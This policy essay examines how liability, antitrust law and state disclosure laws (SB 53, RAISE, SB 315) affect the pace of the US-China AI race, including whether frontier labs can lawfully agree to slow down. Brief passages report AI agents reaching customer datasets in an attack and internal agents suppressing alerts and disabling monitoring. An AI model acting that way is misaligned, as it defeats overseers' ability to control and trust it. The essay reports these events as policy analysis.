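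Unequal payment would not necessarily shrink the United States' lead by much, because speed depends on more than money. In the numerical example, a 2% chance of a $20 billion claim implies a premium of about $400 million, before the insurer's costs and profit. If the company spent $20 billion a year on compute and paid the premium out of that budget, it would lose 2% of its compute. Even if progress slowed by the full 2%, the lead would shrink by about a week a year. The company would lose sales during three more months of testing, but its researchers could still use the model internally.

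For products, the objection is strong against liability alone but fairly weak if deployers must also answer for foreign developers and every seller must carry insurance. A Chinese developer must then either buy insurance or give up American customers. It can still build models for China and its armed forces, but American companies lose little time by comparison.

Liability for internal testing is harder to defend against the objection. It would address the danger that the Hugging Face attack exposed, but for now it would fall almost entirely on developers that American or European courts can reach. The delay might be small if liability led these developers to contain their tests better, but if the possible damages were large enough to make them postpone the research itself, Chinese laboratories would gain all the time lost.

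## Safety agreements among American labs and antitrust law

AI developers could also slow the race by agreement, without waiting for Congress or a court. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each promised to slow down as long as the others did, none would fall behind the other two. But antitrust law exists to stop competitors from agreeing to compete less, and a promise to develop products more slowly looks like such an agreement.

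### What Section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, it would outlaw most business contracts, so the Supreme Court has long held that it bans only unreasonable restraints. Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must show that the agreement substantially harms competition, and the defendants can reply that it also benefits competition, for example by making a better product possible. The plaintiff still wins if a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit. A few kinds of agreement between competitors, including those that fix prices or limit output, are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without considering any justification.

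Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. The Justice Department can prosecute per se violations as crimes, with prison terms of up to ten years for executives. But Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a developer that decides alone to slow down does not break it, even if competitors then do the same.

The legal scholar Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, identifies two Supreme Court decisions as the main obstacles to a joint slowdown. In one, *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the association that runs American college sport had limited how many football games universities could show on television. The Court said that limits on output are ordinarily illegal per se because they are very likely to harm competition. Felstead warns that a court could treat a joint pause as such a limit, since the labs would be agreeing to stop developing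 and releasing products.

The NCAA decision was slightly more favourable to cooperation than this statement. The Court did not apply the per se rule, because colleges cannot stage a football season without agreeing on some things, such as the rules of the game. It applied the rule of reason instead, but still struck down the television limits. AI companies would struggle to claim the same exception, because each can build and sell a model without its competitors' help.

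*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is a bigger problem for the labs. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to bid against each other on price, and the society argued that such bidding would lead to poor and dangerous work. The Court called this defence a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Under the decision, defendants may argue that an agreement improves competition, but even under the rule of reason they may not argue that competition itself is too dangerous for their industry, which is the usual argument for slowing the AI race.

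Felstead thinks a court might look more favorably on a monitored pause, because the risks of AI are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not parties to any transaction. That distinction seems weak, because a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, and the Court still told the engineers that only Congress could change the policy.

Companies have misused this kind of cooperation before. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay those controls, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI labs that agreed on a common safety standard could likewise come to treat it as a maximum.

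### Three designs of a pause

Felstead applies these rules to a scheme proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and the other developers, once notified, stop work on similar models. Work resumes after the developers have investigated the danger and the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

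In the voluntary design, each lab decides for itself whether to stop, under pressure from the public. The legal risk is low because the labs have not agreed on anything, but no lab can be confident that the others will stop. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from technology, called on all labs to pause their training runs for six months. No lab paused, although tens of thousands of people signed the letter.

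In a shared-auditor design, each lab signs a separate contract with the same outside body, which runs the tests and tells labs when to stop. Felstead considers this easier to defend but still risky, because one lab's failed test holds back another lab's product. Courts call such an arrangement "hub and spoke" and look for an understanding among the companies around the hub. Toys "R" Us lost a case of this kind in 2000. It had persuaded toy manufacturers one by one not to sell certain toys to discount warehouses, and several had agreed only if their competitors did the same.

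AI labs would have a similar motive. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range of danger, a lab benefits from pacing only if its rivals pace too, so it would want to know that the others were signing before it signed. If every lab would sign regardless of the others, the contracts would be much safer legally, but the labs would have little need for a joint scheme. A plaintiff could also propose a less restrictive alternative, in which the auditor publishes its results and each lab decides for itself what to do.

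The formal agreement, in which the labs promise one another to stop, is the most likely to hold but also the most likely to be illegal per se. Felstead points out that the features that make a pause work, such as notification, verification and penalties for leaving, also prove the agreement's existence and terms. A lab's lawyers might therefore advise against joining even if they thought the agreement could survive in court. The case could last years, and state attorneys general could sue even if federal officials chose not to.

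### From an inquiry to a lawsuit

In early 2026, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share federal antitrust enforcement, opened a joint public inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors. The agencies had withdrawn their previous guidelines in December 2024. According to Felstead, several submissions asked them to protect safety work among AI labs.

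In June the Anthropic Institute published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system would design its own successor without human help. Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The essay called for several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check on one another. It also said that a credible pause needs rules for what starts it, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic conceded that stopping alone would only change which company was in front.

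Senior employees of several leading labs made a similar appeal in July, in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX's AI business and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly endorsed the proposals in Amodei's pacing plan on 12 September, the day he published it. According to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), Altman promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access that Anthropic had offered, and wrote that AI progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Amodei had suggested that the government issue a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption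 or a law before starting.

Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. The plaintiffs say that the companies agreed to slow down, largely through the statements of 12 September, and that the slowdown will make subscriptions less valuable. They also cite the employees' July statement as a sign that the coordination began earlier. They do not object to a company slowing down alone or asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

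Proving an agreement will be difficult but perhaps not impossible. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar conduct by competitors is not enough, and that a complaint must contain facts that suggest they agreed. But an agreement does not require a contract or a meeting. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema manager sent eight film distributors the same letter, naming all eight as recipients and asking them to impose restrictions on other cinemas. The distributors went along, and the Court inferred an agreement because each knew the others had received the same invitation. Amodei's essay was an even more public invitation than that letter, and his competitors responded to it within a day.

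However, the distributors in that case did impose the restrictions. It is much less clear that the AI companies have carried out a common plan, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new models in the autumn. The subscribers would also have to show how much better their chatbots would have been without the alleged agreement. The July statement is poor evidence for them, because antitrust law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for a rule, even one that would limit competition.

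The case is at an early stage, and the AP report includes no response from the companies. But the lawsuit may already discourage cooperation. Any joint slowdown would give the plaintiffs the coordinated conduct that their complaint lacks, so each company has a legal reason to set its own pace of development and to explain its decision in terms of its own models.

Officials have been unwilling to remove that risk. At a Senate hearing that month, Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption, because they could collude and stifle competition. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The companies still approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption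 for a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called their bid "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

A company can consistently ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. If it wants a common rule but expects Congress to do nothing, it may see an agreement among the labs as the next best option. Ferguson's suspicion is still reasonable, because an exemption without regulation would let the companies write the limits themselves.

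### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor should assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board should oversee all of this. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The Accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it morally binding.

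In early December, the companies agreed on a schedule. By 31 December, each is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors' work has no deadline.

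The Accord contains no limit on speed or output, so it carries much less antitrust risk than a pause. That risk could grow if the companies used their regular meetings to agree on release dates. Ferguson attended the December meeting as a vice chair of the government's AI task force, but an official's presence would not make such an agreement lawful. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that officials had known of their scheme to prop up petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that official approval gives no immunity unless a statute provides it.

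### Routes to lawful coordination

New agency guidance is the most modest option. The old guidelines described "safety zones" for collaborations that were unlikely to harm competition. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests reinstating and updating them to explicitly protect AI safety research. Ferguson may be open to this, since he voted against withdrawing the old guidelines. Guidance can reassure companies about federal enforcement, but it does not bind courts or private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit.

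The labs could describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, which would state whether the department currently intended to challenge it. The letter would not prevent private lawsuits. These letters usually take months, but in 2020 the department promised answers within seven days for projects responding to the pandemic. Most of the unnamed antitrust specialists quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance or review letters. The Chamber, a business lobby, published selected answers without a count, so the survey is better evidence of the range of views than of how common each one was.

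The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already covers joint research. It requires courts to judge qualifying ventures under the rule of reason, and can limit damages to actual losses instead of triple that amount. Joint experiments, tests and exchanges of research results could qualify. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic jointly evaluated only models they had already released, possibly because they feared antitrust scrutiny of work on unreleased ones. The Act would be most useful for extending such tests to unreleased models. It excludes agreements that limit output, so it does not cover an agreement to pause. Felstead proposes amending it to allow temporary limits in response to specific dangers, with government review.

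Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies for national defence. Companies that follow the agreement have a defence against antitrust claims, including private ones. Neither guidance nor a review letter provides that defence. The Attorney General must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the purpose, and officials supervise the companies' meetings. The government used this power during the pandemic to let medical suppliers coordinate the distribution of protective equipment. A pact on securing model weights would fit the statute fairly well. A limit on the pace of AI development would be hard to justify under it, because Congress wrote the provision mainly to increase the supply of goods needed for defence. This administration also has no wish to sponsor such a limit.

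Congress could also require developers to stop when their models cross a specified danger threshold. Companies that obey a binding law are not conspiring, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. The law would also bind companies that refused to join an agreement, and elected officials would set the threshold. Felstead calls action by Congress the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

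### The exemption before Congress

Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate in July. The bill would exempt two kinds of conduct from antitrust law. Companies could exchange information about AI security risks, including theft, weapons, loss of human control and AI that improves itself. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI to reduce those risks, provided they notified the Justice Department beforehand.

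The bill's sponsors publicly presented it as a bill about China. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) describes threats such as distillation and lists support from Google, the Heritage Foundation and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, but neither senator mentions agreements to delay AI in his statement. Many of the endorsers discuss only sharing information about threats, so backing for the bill is not good evidence of support for a joint slowdown.

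The exemption would protect only companies that could prove they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing security risks, with no more than an insubstantial part of the action serving any other purpose. Suppose three labs each spend $20 billion a year on research computing and agree to cut it by a quarter. Each would save $5 billion without falling behind the other two. A plaintiff would argue that they made the agreement to save money, and the labs would have to persuade a court otherwise, possibly after years of litigation. The exemption would help the labs defend themselves but would not prevent lawsuits.

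The exemption also explicitly prohibits price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts only in exchanges of information, not in agreements to delay AI, although Banks's office describes the prohibition without that limit. The requirements of good faith and exclusive purpose would still rule out many abuses, and Congress could easily close the gap by applying the prohibition to both. The companies' notices would be secret, and the Justice Department could use them only to decide whether to seek an injunction, so customers and excluded competitors might never learn what the labs had agreed to.

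Representative Bob Latta had drafted an earlier version in June. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would have required notice to the FTC as well as the Attorney General, and either could have ended the protection by finding that the companies were acting in bad faith or unreasonably restricting competition. According to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026), senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. Congress has enacted none of these proposals.

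### Whether an exemption would protect incumbents

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful labs in one country would decide how fast the technology should advance. He competes with those labs, but his point about who writes the rules does not depend on that.

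Companies have used safety standards to keep out competing products. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited new members to an association that wrote fire safety codes. The recruits packed its annual meeting and voted down a proposal to approve plastic pipes. The Supreme Court refused to shield the steel pipe makers from antitrust liability. One of the Chamber's specialists warned that companies have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. An AI standard could have a similar effect if it required, for example, a safety team of several hundred people, which Google could afford but a start-up could not.

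A speed limit that binds only its signatories affects competition differently. It keeps the signatories in the same order and saves them money, but it also lets outsiders catch up, which a company trying to keep out competitors would not want. The signatories could protect themselves by acting against outsiders. Google rents out computing power and Nvidia sells most of the chips, so a group that included both could refuse to supply any lab that ignored its limits. That refusal would make the slowdown much more effective, but it would also be a boycott.

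If a private agreement leaves outsiders alone, they can undercut it, but if it puts pressure on them, it becomes the kind of exclusion that critics fear. A law that binds every developer avoids both problems, at least within the country. If Congress prefers an antitrust exemption, it could require the companies to publish their terms, let any developer join, and forbid them to deny chips or computing power to those that don't. It could also set an expiry date, so that the companies would have to justify the limit again.

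### Free riders at home and abroad

A free rider gains from others' restraint without restraining itself. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign the White House Accord, but staying out saves them little more than the cost of an audit. They would gain far more by staying out of an agreement that limited how fast labs develop AI.

Suppose the leading American labs pause for six months while an American lab four months behind them and a Chinese lab six months behind them continue at full speed. If neither outsider relied on learning from the leaders, the American outsider would end up two months ahead of the paused labs, and the Chinese lab would draw level with them. The United States would keep a two-month lead through the company that refused to pause. An American lab that stays out therefore weakens the slowdown but preserves some of the national lead, while a Chinese lab that continues also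 reduces that lead. Persuading every American lab to join would make the domestic slowdown more effective but sacrifice more of the lead over China.

Foreign labs outside the agreement would also win customers who did not want to wait for the next American model. But a joint slowdown would leave those labs less to copy, and how much that would slow them is uncertain. Bringing them into the agreement would raise further legal problems, because European and Chinese competition law both restrict agreements to limit technical development. An American antitrust exemption would not protect the labs from European Union fines, even if every signatory were American.

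The effect of an agreement among American labs on the lead depends on its terms. The table gives the author's own assessment of possible terms.

| Term | Effect on the lead over China | What an outsider gains | Antitrust risk now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing reports of theft and distillation | May lengthen it | Nothing, and copying gets harder | Low |
| Sharing testing methods | Almost none | Free use of the tests, if published | Low |
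| Sharing accident reports | Almost none, unless they reveal training methods | Lessons about safety, if published | Low |
| Outside audits | Small | The cost of an audit | Low |
| Joint delay of releases | Small in capability, larger in sales | Customers | High |
| Joint limit on training or research | Up to a month for each month of delay | Time | Highest |

Sharing security findings is the easiest case. Banks's office cites public reports that Chinese actors used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to extract millions of interactions from American models. If one lab closes an account, its operator can open another at a different lab, but a shared list of payment details and suspicious behaviour would let every lab block that operator. In Gan's model, a follower that learns less from the leader takes longer to catch up, so a security agreement could give American labs some of the extra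 time they would need if they agreed to slow down.

Sharing testing methods gives away little advantage because they show what a model can do without showing how to build one. If a Chinese lab copied the tests without contributing to the work, that would still be welcome, since its models might become safer. Some tests need protection, particularly those for biological weapons, because their questions could be dangerous. Sharing safety techniques also requires more caution. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, partly to make AI follow human wishes. It also made chatbots far more useful, so sharing such a technique can help a rival catch up.

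Limits on speed do give up some lead, although Amodei wrote in September that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage. He was describing a possible agreement with rival states on AI that improves itself, and he would be right if both sides kept to the same limit. If American labs alone adopted a limit, the loss would stay small only for a while. Suppose automated research could make American labs four times as fast as today, and they agreed to go only twice as fast. Against a Chinese lab working at today's speed, their lead would still grow by a month every month. If the Chinese lab then automated its own research and reached the same fourfold speed, the Americans would lose two months of lead every month, and a six-month lead would be gone in three.

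The antitrust exemption in the Schiff-Banks bill would not prevent an injunction against a safety agreement if the Attorney General showed that the agreement was likely to increase AI security risks overall. Under the bill, those risks include China developing or deploying AI that seriously threatens national security. An Attorney General who believed that slowing American labs would help China could use this provision against almost any agreement to slow AI development, but would find it hard to use against an agreement to share security findings.

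The labs could reduce the danger by agreeing that a speed limit would end automatically if a foreign competitor came too close. They would need a steady measure of the lead, because by Raschka's method a single new model can cut the gap by months. If the measure used only the latest release, the limit could end suddenly. An average over several releases would react more slowly but make the limit easier for the labs to plan around.

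## Disclosure duties and what they cost

A company can publish its safety tests without consulting its competitors, so disclosure avoids the antitrust problems of a joint slowdown. Three American states have passed disclosure laws for frontier developers: SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. Only California's has taken effect, on 1 January 2026, so most cost figures are still estimates.

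### What the three laws require

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heaviest duties apply only to "large" developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

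A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon such as a pathogen, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evading control. The framework covers ten topics, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what it then does, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft.

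With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can publish this on the day of release, so the law imposes no waiting period. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessments of the risk from using its models internally, usually every three months.

SB 53 does not set a minimum level of safety. Developers only have to explain whether and how they manage the risks it covers, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. But a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework breaks the law. It can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Companies therefore have an incentive to promise little and to loosen promises that become inconvenient.

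The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat most of California's wording, including both thresholds. They differ mainly in their deadlines, penalties and checks.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
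| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Registration with the state | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
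| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |

A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of the revenue at which a developer becomes large, while EU fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover.

All three laws define incidents narrowly. A developer must report a theft of model weights or a loss of control if it injures or kills someone, and any harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises. It must also report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. According to Xinhua, OpenAI's agents reached five customer datasets in the July attack on Hugging Face. An intrusion of that size might not count as an incident under these laws.

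New York's bill originally required audits too, but lawmakers removed the requirement after months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the original bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. She signed the final version in March 2026.

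Lawyers disagree about whether the three state laws impose separate compliance costs. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call the laws an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a "de facto national compliance standard". The second description fits the laws' texts better. The ten framework topics are almost identical in all three, so a company can use one document in every state, and a company that meets the 72-hour deadline also meets California's. The main additional requirement is Illinois's audit.

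### Whether the laws reach Chinese developers

None of the three laws exempts foreign companies. Under California's law, deploying a model includes making it available for others to copy or modify, so publishing open weights counts as deployment. New York's law applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, which would include a Chinese model running on a server in Buffalo.

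Many Chinese models may still fall below the compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, about 30 times what DeepSeek used to train V3. By the usual formula, a model with 50 billion active parameters would need about 330 trillion tokens of training data to reach it. Chinese developers that use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning could reach it sooner.

The penalties in the table apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Alibaba takes in far more than that, but a younger laboratory may not. Smaller frontier developers still have to report incidents and publish basic facts about each model, but a small Chinese laboratory could ignore California's law without risking a fine under it.

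New York and Illinois will require large developers to register before operating a frontier model in the state. The fine for failing to register is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is too little to matter to a company the size of Alibaba. Publicity may matter more, because both states will publish lists of registered companies. From 2027, an American bank choosing a model will be able to check whether its Chinese supplier is listed. California has no such list, so checking compliance there means searching each developer's website.

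### California's first year

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53, alleging that OpenAI broke its own safety commitments when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied (Nolan, 2026). The watchdog's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because of "how low the floor SB 53 sets is" (Fortune, 2026). The state attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing the law.

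California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack under its much older Unfair Competition Law. SB 53 allows penalties up to 400 times as high per violation, but the state would have had to prove that OpenAI breached SB 53's narrower duties. Goryachev (2026) writes in *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53* that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked in August for it to cover monitoring models during training and evaluation.

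Compliance is hard to judge from outside because incident reports and the summaries on internal use are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals every year, which will show whether any developers have reported anything, but not which ones.

### Staff, tests and paperwork

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimated the cost of such laws in his 2025 essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He estimated the annual budgets of two non-profits that test models for dangerous capabilities at $5 million for METR and $15 million for Apollo Research. Because companies pay higher salaries, he allowed $25 million for the same work. He expected GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so the tests would add 0.03% to 0.1% to that cost. People who worked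 at AI labs told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a total of about 1%.

Alexander treats a tenfold advantage in compute as a lead of one to two years. If each tenfold increase adds the same lead, a company with a fixed budget loses one to two years multiplied by log₁₀ of the factor by which its costs rise. A 1% rise in costs would set the company back two or three days. The loss does not grow from year to year unless the percentage does.

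A European estimate of paperwork costs is also low. A 2021 study for the European Commission found that a company would spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting up a quality-management system for high-risk AI and about €71,000 a year maintaining it. Documenting a frontier model is harder, but even a hundred times the higher set-up figure is only €33 million.

The laws add even less cost for companies that were already doing the work. California's legislature found that the major developers were publishing safety frameworks voluntarily before SB 53, so Alexander's $25 million figure includes much that they would have spent anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, according to Axios, which suggests they find the costs tolerable, although they may also like a rule that costs more for competitors who are less prepared. SB 53's opponents included the Silicon Valley Leadership Group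 and the Chamber of Progress, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

The best reason to think 1% is too low is that Alexander compares the costs with an enormous training run. An Nvidia H100 chip working at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so reaching the legal threshold of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours, or roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. For a model just above that threshold, $25 million of testing would add 18% to the cost of training. Substantially modified versions need new reports too, so a company with many medium-sized releases would pay repeatedly. The objection is serious for smaller American developers but much weaker for the few companies whose models determine the national lead.

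Staff time may be a better measure of the burden of disclosure than money, because few people can test a frontier model for dangerous biological knowledge. A laboratory that assigns them to reports may have nobody else to do their research. New York's new AI office can also add reporting requirements without another vote in the legislature.

Alexander concedes that he could be wrong by a factor of ten, and that several such rules together might change the outcome of a close race. By his measure, a 10% rise in costs would cause a delay of two to four weeks. Ten rules that each raised costs that much would cause a delay of five to ten months, about as long as the American lead. His argument supports the existing disclosure laws much better than it supports adding to them indefinitely.

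Alexander expects more harm from laws on the use of AI, such as the one Colorado passed in 2024, which required yearly assessments from organisations that use AI to make important decisions. Thousands of schools, hospitals and small businesses have to do that kind of paperwork, and many might decide not to use AI. He thinks China is most likely to win in applications, so he considers delays there worse than delays in training frontier models.

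### Delay

The insiders' 1% figure includes delay, but a percentage of spending is a poor way to measure delay. Suppose that writing a report and having lawyers review it postpones every release by two weeks. A company with three releases a year trains its next model in the meantime, so each product reaches customers two weeks later than it would have, and the delays don't add up to six weeks a year. The American lead in public models shrinks by two weeks once, and the lead in capability hardly changes because researchers can already use the finished model.

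Delays before internal use set a company back more. SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how it reviews its risk assessments before using a model extensively internally. The law does not require a wait, but a company that promises to finish a month of tests first must do so or publish a change. With three generations of models a year, it could lose up to three months of access to its best research tool, though it could keep using the previous model. Anthropic's 14-day wait would mean a correspondingly shorter loss of access, and including it in the framework would make it enforceable.

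A test may also reveal a problem that takes months to fix. Testing is meant to cause such delays, which depend on what the developer finds and how much risk it will accept. None of the three laws forces a company to hold back a model after a bad result if the company's framework allows the release.

### What a foreign competitor could learn

Developers may redact what they must to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. Illinois lets developers require auditors to read sensitive material on the premises, without copying it or taking notes.

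A Chinese laboratory that read an American developer's framework would learn which capabilities the developer considers dangerous, how it tests for them and who reviews the results. A model's report would add its release date, languages, permitted uses and a summary of its risks. Neither document has to describe the model's architecture, training data or algorithms, which a follower needs most. The test results could show a rival what is possible and therefore worth attempting, but anyone can learn much the same by using the released model.

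The confidential reports are a greater risk. Every few months, summaries of what unreleased models might do will go to an emergency agency in California, a financial regulator in New York and eventually an emergency agency in Illinois. California and Illinois tell their officials to limit access to people who need the information, and New York tells its officials to limit it to authorised staff. Even so, a foreign intelligence service would have three new targets. The summaries concern risks rather than training methods, so stealing them would help a rival much less than stealing a model. They would still be safer in a single federal office with experience of classified material.

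The laws might also make model weights harder to steal. Alexander calls SB 53 the strictest AI cybersecurity regulation because developers must explain how they secure unreleased weights. If a theft would erase a six-month lead, lowering the chance of theft by one or two percentage points would make up for the two or three days of delay the duties cause. It is uncertain whether the duties would lower it that much, because a company can publish a weak security plan and follow it.

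### How disclosure could slow a race

In SB 53, California's legislature wrote that transparency can advance competition as well as accountability and trust. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the strategy as building an evidence base for future regulation without freezing the technology. The law was not passed to slow AI down, so any slowing would come indirectly, from what people do with the disclosed information.

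Customers, investors and employees can penalise a company that tests less than its competitors. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its commitments only because OpenAI had published them. The complaint attracted attention but did not stop the release. Concern for reputation probably restrains a company that sells to banks and hospitals, which have their own regulators to satisfy, more than one whose users mainly want the strongest model.

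Published findings can also become evidence in court. Boone reports that California's complaint against OpenAI cites two of the company's disclosures. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research showing that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A company that publishes such a finding and continues anyway will struggle to claim it did not know of the danger, so it has a reason to fix the problem first.

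A developer also has a reason to look less closely for accidents, or to publish less about them. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only about a third of the losses of control that it acknowledged to California's investigators. A legal duty to report reduces this temptation because staying silent also breaks the law, and SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the definition of an incident is so narrow that developers probably still decide for themselves whether to publish most of what goes wrong. A broader definition, with some legal protection for companies that report promptly, would give them less reason to hide accidents. Regulators would have to limit that protection carefully, or it would weaken the liability that makes companies cautious.

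Finally, a developer that knows its competitors are testing properly has less reason to fear losing ground by doing the same. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range of danger, firms pace if they expect others to pace, but they need to notice cheating quickly. The state laws do little to help them notice it, because a company publishes its report when it releases a model, and its competitors would have found out about the model then anyway. The earlier information on internal use goes only to officials, who cannot pass it to competitors simply to reassure them.

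### When information makes firms hurry

Knowing more about a competitor can also make a developer less careful. Armstrong and colleagues' model shows this for two teams that know each other's capabilities. The stronger team is ahead by Δ, and e again stands for enmity. The weaker team will cut its safety until a risky victory is worth no more to it than defeat. To stay in front, the stronger team can then choose a safety level of at most Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e exceeds 1, so a small lead limits how safe it can be.

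With full enmity (e = 1), a team 0.8 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20% chance of disaster. If it is only 0.1 ahead, the chance is 90%. Publishing capabilities is therefore most dangerous when it reveals a close race, and harmless in this model when the leader is far enough ahead.

The leading American laboratories already know they are close, because they can test each other's products within hours of a release. They learn little more about the race from a safety report published the same day. News about unreleased models could affect the race much more. If Google learned in March that OpenAI had an internal model it planned to sell in June, Google might shorten its own tests to release something first. Publishing the quarterly summaries would help firms detect cheating on an agreement to slow down, but without an agreement it could provoke that kind of rush.

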